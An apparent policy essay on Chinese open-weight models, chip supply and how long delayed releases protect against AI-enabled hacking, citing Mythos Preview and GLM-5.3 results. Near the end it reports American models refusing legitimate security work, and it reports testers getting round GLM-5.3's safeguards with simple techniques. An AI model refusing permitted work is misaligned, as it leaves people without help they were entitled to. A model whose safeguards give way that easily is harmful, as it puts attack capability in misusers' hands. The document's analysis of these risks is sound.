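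A company short of chips cannot serve everyone who wants its model, but other companies can if it publishes the weights. Moonshot stopped accepting new users in July because it lacked computing capacity, according to ChinaTechNews' *China's AI firms are winning global attention but not the profit race* (2026). By late August it was negotiating with Microsoft, Amazon and Google about hosting Kimi K3 and wanted up to 30% of the revenue. China Economic Review's *China’s Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over revenue sharing* (2026) describes the talks as early-stage.

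Suppose Moonshot had enough chips to sell $100 million of access to K3 a year, while American cloud companies could sell $500 million. A 30% share of their sales would bring Moonshot $150 million a year without requiring it to buy more chips.

Moonshot could try to get this benefit without publishing K3 by licensing it privately to cloud companies, as Anthropic does with its closed models. But Moonshot would have to trust American companies to guard its weights, and many foreign customers would rather run a Chinese model on computers they control. Published weights also attract attention. According to Interconnects, appearing to keep up with the frontier is crucial to Chinese laboratories' fundraising and adoption.

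If this argument is right, more chips could make Chinese companies less open. A company that can serve all its customers itself could lose revenue to others that host its model. Alibaba and ByteDance, which keep their newest flagship models closed, have far more money for chips than the start-ups that publish theirs. But they also have large businesses that can use a closed model, so chips may not be the main reason they keep their flagships closed.

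### Pressures to withhold

Investors eventually want revenue, and anyone can host a model released under the MIT licence without paying its developer. Moonshot is preparing to list its shares, which gives it a reason to charge large users. The funding trouble that Lambert expects at Chinese laboratories would increase the pressure to charge, although a company short of money might also publish a strong model to attract investors.

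Keeping weights closed doesn't guarantee higher prices. Alibaba charges $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens for the closed Qwen4-Max. That is a quarter less than the $2 and $6 it charged overseas users for its open predecessor, Qwen3.8-Max, at launch (Zhang, 2026, *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models*). The price is probably lower in part because customers can choose Kimi or DeepSeek instead.

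Developers have less reason to publish larger models. These models cost more to train, so the developer has more to earn back, and they need more hardware, so fewer users can run them. Kimi K3 has nearly 3 trillion parameters and Qwen3.8-Max has 2.4 trillion. Even GLM-5.3, a smaller model, needs at least 217 gigabytes, according to KIberblick. Publishing a very large model therefore mainly helps cloud companies, which then compete with the developer for paying customers. This may be why the new licences mostly target large companies.

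Beijing could also restrict what developers release. On October 16 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Companies would need approval before sharing frontier models abroad. The draft would exempt technology that is already public and simplify licensing for open-source exports.

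In *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, Brand and Lambert (2026) call the reaction to the draft overblown because open-source technology would get automatic approval. They add that the rules may be aimed more at foreign takeovers like Meta's attempt to buy the Chinese start-up Manus, which Beijing blocked. Other observers worry that the government could later use the same framework to regulate Chinese AI more tightly.

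The worry is reasonable, because the exemption for public technology protects only models that companies have already published. If the final list covers new flagship models, their developers would need approval before releasing them. Beijing could then delay a release by making approval less automatic. For now, the draft suggests that the government wants to keep open releases easy.

American policy could also make publishing weights less rewarding. The Department of Homeland Security has restricted DeepSeek and its models in federal civilian procurement, according to Brand and Lambert. Private companies can still use the models, so the order alone is unlikely to change DeepSeek's plans.

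### What DeepSeek's founder has said

In his 2024 interview, Liang Wenfeng said DeepSeek would not become a closed developer, because building a strong technical ecosystem mattered more. He also thought keeping a model closed gave its developer only a temporary advantage. ChinaTalk notes that DeepSeek has released every model since R1 under the MIT licence.

In the answers The Low Down translated from the leaked minutes of his talk to investors, Liang does not promise to keep publishing DeepSeek's weights, though ChinaTalk thinks he implicitly assumed that future AI systems would be open. He did say that model companies could not make windfall profits, because competitors differ only in time and cost. If so, DeepSeek would gain little by closing its weights, since customers could soon get a similar model elsewhere.

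DeepSeek earns money from open models by running them cheaply. In February 2025 it calculated that charging R1's prices for all use of its models would bring in $562,027 a day, about six and a half times the cost of running them. Its actual revenue was substantially lower, partly because its website and app were free. Liang hoped for a few hundred million dollars of revenue from businesses in 2026, and said that selling access could support a listed company even if technical progress stopped. After the leak he reportedly delayed the plan to list DeepSeek's shares, which postpones pressure from public shareholders.

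Liang also said that China has too many companies building large models and that only three or four would remain in real competition. Open models would then depend more on each remaining company. Alibaba's decision to close Qwen4-Max had little effect because Moonshot had just published a strong competitor. With fewer developers, a similar decision could leave a gap of several months.

### Open models from outside China

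If Chinese companies stopped publishing, the best new open models would come from elsewhere. In late October the French company Mistral released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4, according to *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (The Next Web, 2026). Amazon released its open model Ergo on December 1. On Amazon's own coding test, Ergo solved 65% of the tasks, while Claude Opus 5.5 solved 85% but cost ten times as much, according to *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (The Rundown AI, 2026). The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on two coding tests.

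By Raschka's measure, Ergo was 175 days behind closed models at its release. So if Chinese developers stopped publishing their best weights, open models from other developers would still be about six months behind, or less if Large 4 is stronger than Ergo. US export controls don't limit those other developers' chips, so a shortage in China would not directly set them back further.

Open models would also take time to fall that far behind, because nobody can recall weights that are already public. DeepSeek stopped offering V4 Pro in September and sent its users to V4.1-Flash, but anyone with a copy of V4 Pro can keep running it. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a closed model released on September 1. If Western open models stay 175 days behind closed models, one of them should match K3.1 Pro around February 23, 2027. The lag would keep growing until then.

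Western companies could also improve the Chinese weights they already have. According to Kimi's announcement, K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with substantially more post-training, so Moonshot made that advance without pre-training a new model. An American company with plenty of chips could try post-training K3.1 Pro further and publish the result.

Western open models partly depend on Chinese ones. Thinking Machines' Inkling learned from Kimi K2.5, and Brand and Lambert cite Nvidia's Nemotron as a model trained on DeepSeek's outputs. If Chinese companies stopped publishing, Western developers would have no new versions of Kimi or DeepSeek to use in training, and their models might fall further behind closed ones.

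The floor also depends on Western companies continuing to publish. Amazon rents out computers, so it can profit when customers run open models on them. Interconnects predicts that American open models will slowly regain users starting in early 2027, and that governments and other institutions will fund open models to avoid depending on a few companies. More users and money would help, but they wouldn't guarantee a model close to the frontier.

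### Four combinations of chips and openness

The lag formula gives a rough idea of how chips and openness together affect the lag. The calculation starts from the three-month lag that Raschka measured in early December and assumes that effective compute at the frontier grows 12-fold a year.

In the case with more chips, Beijing lets Chinese developers receive the H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong. The compute ratio falls from about ten to just under eight, which shortens the lag by about a month. In the case with fewer chips, Chinese companies lose all the computing power they rent abroad, which lengthens the lag by about two months. If Chinese companies stop publishing their best weights, the lag depends on non-Chinese open models instead.

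| Chip supply | Chinese companies publish their best weights | Chinese companies keep them closed |
|---|---|---|
| More chips | about 2 months | about 6 months |
| Fewer chips | about 5 months | about 6 months |

If Chinese developers stopped publishing their best weights, open models would fall further behind closed ones, by about four months if the developers had more chips but only about one month if they had fewer. Once Chinese companies keep their best models closed, their chip supply hardly affects how far open models lag.

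Western open models also limit how far a chip shortage can widen the gap. Even if Chinese models fell 12 to 24 months behind, as Anthropic thinks possible, open models would stay about six months behind closed ones as long as Western developers kept up their current pace. All these figures would be higher on stricter tests such as CAISI's, and the six-month estimate is based mainly on a single model from Amazon.

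Companies can also delay publishing their weights. If Moonshot had published Kimi K3 only when it launched K3.1 Pro, the weights would have come out 88 days later. If every leading Chinese developer did the same, a three-month lag between open and closed models would grow to almost six months, about the same as if they published nothing.

Some of the four combinations are more likely than others, because chip supply affects the decision to publish. Developers who lose their rented chips will have more reason to let foreign companies run their models. The two-month lag is less likely, because it would require Chinese companies to keep giving away their best models after they had enough chips to serve more customers themselves.

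## How much protection a wider gap would give delayed releases

A delayed release protects only until a rival publishes equally capable weights. If a Western developer plans to wait D months and the first rival publishes after L months, the delay protects for D or L months, whichever is shorter.

| Planned delay (D) | Months protected if L = 4 | Months protected if L = 7 | Months protected if L = 11 |
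|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 months | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 12 months | 4 | 7 | 11 |

A wider gap therefore helps only developers who plan to wait longer than their rivals currently take to catch up. By the lag formula, Chinese companies would fall about two months further behind if they lost all the chips they rent abroad. If that raised L from 4 to 6 months, a 12-month delay would give two more months of protection, but a three-month delay would give no more than it does now.

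Developers have to choose D without knowing L, which lowers the protection they can expect. Suppose a rival is equally likely to publish after three months or after 11, an average of seven. A seven-month delay would protect for only three months if the rival publishes early, and for seven if it publishes late, because the delay ends first. The average protection is therefore five months.

### Developers behind the frontier

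L equals the measured lag only for a developer whose own model is at the frontier. Most Western companies that publish weights are further behind. Amazon's Ergo, for example, was about six months behind the frontier when it came out, and the stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro was already available, so delaying Ergo would have given no protection. If Chinese models had been 11 months behind instead of three, a long enough delay could have given about five months of protection.

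Other Western developers could also catch up during a delay. Even if Chinese developers needed 11 months to match an American laboratory's frontier model, delaying a release by a year would give only about six months of protection unless companies that catch up as fast as Amazon also delayed their releases.

### The lag in the dangerous skill

How long a delay protects depends on how far open models lag in the ability the developer is worried about. Epoch AI estimates an average lag of four months for general capability, but six to seven months for GLM-5.3's cyber skills. A year-long delay meant to keep hacking skills out of circulation would therefore protect for six to seven months rather than four. The cyber lag can also be shorter than the general one. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 comparable to a six-month-old closed model overall but to a four-month-old one on cyber tasks.

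Even within cybersecurity, the protection a delay gives depends on the skill. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* distinguishes finding a flaw in software from writing an exploit, the code that takes advantage of it. In Z.ai's own tests, reported in *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% at finding flaws, compared with 83.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. At writing exploits, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. A delay would no longer have protected against flaw-finding, but it could still have protected against exploit-writing.

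Kimi K3 completed UK AISI's simulation of a whole attack on a corporate network once, but TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* notes that the network had no defenders and that the model was not penalized for setting off alerts. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a version of Claude Mythos Preview had completed the same attack in six of 10 attempts by May.

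A chip shortage might lengthen the lag in hacking skills less than the general lag. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 much better at writing exploits by training GLM-5.2 further, without pre-training a new model. The company had trained the model to find flaws but had not intended such a large gain in exploiting them. A developer with too few chips to build a larger model could still make a smaller one much better at hacking.

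### What defenders did with Mythos Preview

Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview is the best available example of what people can do before a dangerous capability spreads, although it was not a delayed open release, since Anthropic does not publish Claude's weights.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026 and limited access because of its hacking ability. Anthropic's last public model before it had found about 500 previously unknown flaws in open-source software, whereas a company researcher said Mythos Preview could find "tens of thousands", according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations early access so they could fix their software. It offered them $100 million in credits and donated $4 million to groups that maintain open-source software, according to *Claude Mythos Preview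 Raises Security Worries*.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by May 22. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. Repairs were much slower in the open-source projects that Anthropic scanned itself.

| Serious flaws in open-source projects, by May 22 | Number |
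|---|---|
| Estimated by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Checked by security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to the projects' maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. Cloud Security Alliance figures list 97 patches for 1,596 reported flaws.

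The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that hardly any of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was withholding the details. He also denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic had already responded to some of this, saying that developers customarily get 90 days to fix a flaw before anyone publishes it and that only half that time had passed since the announcement. It also thought its count had missed some patches, but conceded that its reports were adding to an overloaded system.

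In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, including power, water and healthcare companies. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) forecast that many other companies would have models of this class within six to 12 months.

### When an open model came close

Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights on August 28, 143 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. That release may have ended defenders' head start on some skills but not others. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic considered the two models comparable at building complete exploits. On longer tasks, Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, but still behind the leading models. Defenders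 probably had nearly five months before an open model could write similar exploits, and longer before one could carry out similar attacks from start to finish.

A five-month lag covers one 90-day repair period and most of another. An 11-month lag would cover three, which could substantially help projects whose volunteers were still working through the first reports.

Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3's release by two weeks and gave selected security partners access first. The delay gave protection for the full two weeks because no other open model matched the model's ability to write exploits in that time. An AI governance researcher quoted by Baptista and Chen knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds. But patching one serious flaw takes two weeks on average, so users had little time to install patches before the release. Z.ai also added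 safeguards, but in simulated tests Fasano and colleagues got around them 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques.

Nobody knows how much harm the five months prevented. About a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3, Nathan Lambert saw so little damage that he thought the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview's weights had leaked in April. A wave of critical flaws in widely used software followed in October and became known as "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely but nervously stood by his view, conceding that "fine" understates the disruption for anyone who had not expected a turbulent period. The calm in September is weak evidence that the delay was unnecessary, because defenders had spent months repairing software by then.

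Those repairs also protect only people who have installed them. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working exploits when Mozilla had published the fixes but not yet sent them to users. It did so for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A longer lag would not help with this unless developers also delivered fixes sooner after writing them.

### Biology

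There is much less evidence for biology. CAISI's assessment estimates which older closed models GLM-5.2 matches overall and on cyber tasks, but not in biology. It does report that GLM-5.2 blocks fewer sensitive biology questions than American models do. UK AISI warns against applying its cyber results to other capabilities. A developer worried about biological weapons therefore has no good estimate of L.

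A given lag may also give less protection in biology than in software. IFP cites research in which current AI models designed working viral genomes and outperformed human virologists at solving laboratory problems. It worries that in some fields nobody can develop defences quickly enough. Mozilla can send a repaired browser to its users within weeks, but testing and manufacturing a vaccine usually takes much longer. Seven months might be enough to repair a lot of software but too short to prepare for a new pathogen.

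### Objections to relying on a lag

The most basic objection is that a lag only postpones the problem. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and wants governments to concentrate on better security. He describes a hacker of doubtful skill who broke into at least 14 companies using two closed models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Together, the models flagged only ten violations in more than 1,000 sessions. Uren thinks the hacker could now do the same with an open model on his own computer.

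Uren is right that the capability will spread, but better security takes time to build, and delaying releases provides some of that time. His example does more to undermine the assumption that closed models are safe in the meantime. If criminals can easily misuse a closed model, withholding its weights prevents less harm, though the developer can still improve the safeguards and close the accounts of people it catches. Open models can also make attacks cheaper. UK AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

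Another difficulty is that a lag of the same number of months covers more and more progress. In November 2025, UK AISI estimated that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. By February it had shortened that to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat even the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*. With a six-month lag, closed models would be about 1.7 times as capable as open ones at cyber tasks at the slower rate, and 2.4 times at the faster one.

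That larger difference helps defenders who have the closed model, because their tools are further ahead of what attackers can download. It hurts everyone else, because they have the same six months to prepare for a bigger jump in what attackers can do. Giving many more organisations early access would help, as would basing the length of a delay on how much of the defensive work is complete. For example, a developer could withhold the weights until maintainers had fixed most of the serious flaws its model had found. But a rival could still release its own weights before they finished.

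Theft could end the protection at any time. If thieves stole and published the weights two months into a year-long delay, the protection would last only two months, however far behind the rivals were. The theft would remove two months of protection if L were 4, and nine months if L were 11. A wider gap therefore makes good security more valuable, and probably makes the weights more attractive to steal. IFP recommends that US agencies agree on security guidelines for model weights and test them in a government facility. A foreign intelligence service might instead keep stolen weights to itself, which would keep the model out of general circulation but give it to one of the most capable attackers.

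Withholding Western models can send users to Chinese ones. Hugging Face used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in involving OpenAI's models after American models refused to help, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both refused a software team's security requests.

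In both cases the problem was refusals, which a developer can reduce without publishing weights. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, for instance, removes some safeguards for approved security professionals. That does not help users who need to run a model on their own computers. A delay hurts these users whenever the withheld model would have been better than the Chinese alternatives. A developer could limit that harm by promising to publish its weights as soon as a rival releases an open model that matches its own in the dangerous skill, since waiting longer would add very little protection.
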